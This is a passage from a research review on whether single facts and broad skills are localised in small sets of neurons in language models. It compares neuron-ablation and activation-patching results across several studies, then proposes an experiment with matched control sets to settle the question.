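| Smallest subset that flips the answer | 1–6 neurons | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped chains with two separate subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median loss of margin, patched from the matching question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
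| Median loss of margin, patched from an unrelated chain | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Median loss of margin when the same neurons are used on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The groups were therefore often not unique, and the whole group was rarely needed. The count of alternatives is a minimum because it covers only subsets of the 12 selected neurons. Separate working subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of 15 chains with an initial margin below 4 and for 4 of 13 with a larger one, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. A smaller margin is easier to overturn, so the number of alternatives depends on the question as well as on how the model stores the information.

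The ranking of all the subsets by effect was almost the same when a chain was reworded, with correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. The same neurons had little effect on chains about other facts.

Activations from an unrelated chain also removed most of the margin, so about half of the damage came from disruption that did not depend on a matching answer. The random control used one draw per question. If the draws were independent, no flips in 32 draws would be compatible with up to about 9% of random groups flipping an answer.

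### Localised, distributed, or localised only for broad skills

The table sets the best evidence for each position beside the comparison that supports it.

| Position | Best evidence | Comparison used | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts are localised | Zeroing 300 neurons removes over 99% of the answer's probability (Yu and Ananiadou) | Random neurons | Neurons for other questions with the same answer |
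| Single facts are distributed | The top 100 MLP neurons supply only 7% to 10% of the positive support for an answer (Yu and Ananiadou) | All neurons with positive scores | Ablation of the remaining supporters |
| Broad skills are localised but single facts are not | Zeroing language neurons harms language about 12 times as much as other domains (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*) | Performance in other domains, and neurons selected for other domains | Single facts tested in the same model by the same method |

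The first two rows are both correct descriptions of the same measurements. In Llama-7B, the importance scores of the top 100 MLP neurons add up to more than the net score of all MLP neurons together. The net score is small because support for the answer and opposition to it nearly cancel, and the top 100 supply less than a tenth of the support. A few neurons can therefore decide whether support outweighs opposition, even when thousands contribute. These sums are approximate, since scores for single neurons need not add exactly.

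Keystone neurons aren't evidence that facts are localised, because the whole model depends on them. Successful edits at random locations don't establish that facts are distributed either, since training can write an answer into weights that never stored it.

Differences in method explain part of several other disagreements. Dai and colleagues measured how much a probability changed, Huang and colleagues counted how often it moved in a given direction, and Niu and colleagues counted changed answers. Ablating the same few neurons could lower a probability by 29%, though less reliably than ablating random neurons lowers it slightly, and still almost never change the answer. Yu and Ananiadou selected neurons for each question and tested them on that question, so their result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that such neurons often fail on other wordings.

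The contrast between skills and facts also comes partly from a difference in method, because Huang and colleagues averaged over far more prompts for skills. The domain neurons are better evidence for localised skills because they passed cross-target controls. But memorised passages, which are much narrower targets, also showed some specificity in Chang and colleagues' tests, so the evidence doesn't support a sharp line between skills and single items.

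The results still conflict on whether neurons for one wording of a fact affect other wordings. Chen and colleagues found that for most facts they hardly do, while Yavuz's groups transferred well. Yavuz patched activations at one token and compared the order of the subsets, which can stay the same even if their effects shrink. Chen and colleagues zeroed weights, which affects every token, and measured whether the model still gave the answer. The two studies also used different models and facts.

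A single experiment could resolve much of this. For each of several hundred facts, a researcher would select neurons using half of the available wordings, then zero them and measure the loss on the other half. The comparison sets would be activity-matched random neurons, neurons selected for another fact with the same relation, and neurons selected for another fact with the same answer. If zeroing the fact's own neurons did much more damage than zeroing any of the comparison sets, that would be good evidence that the model needs a small set of neurons for that fact.
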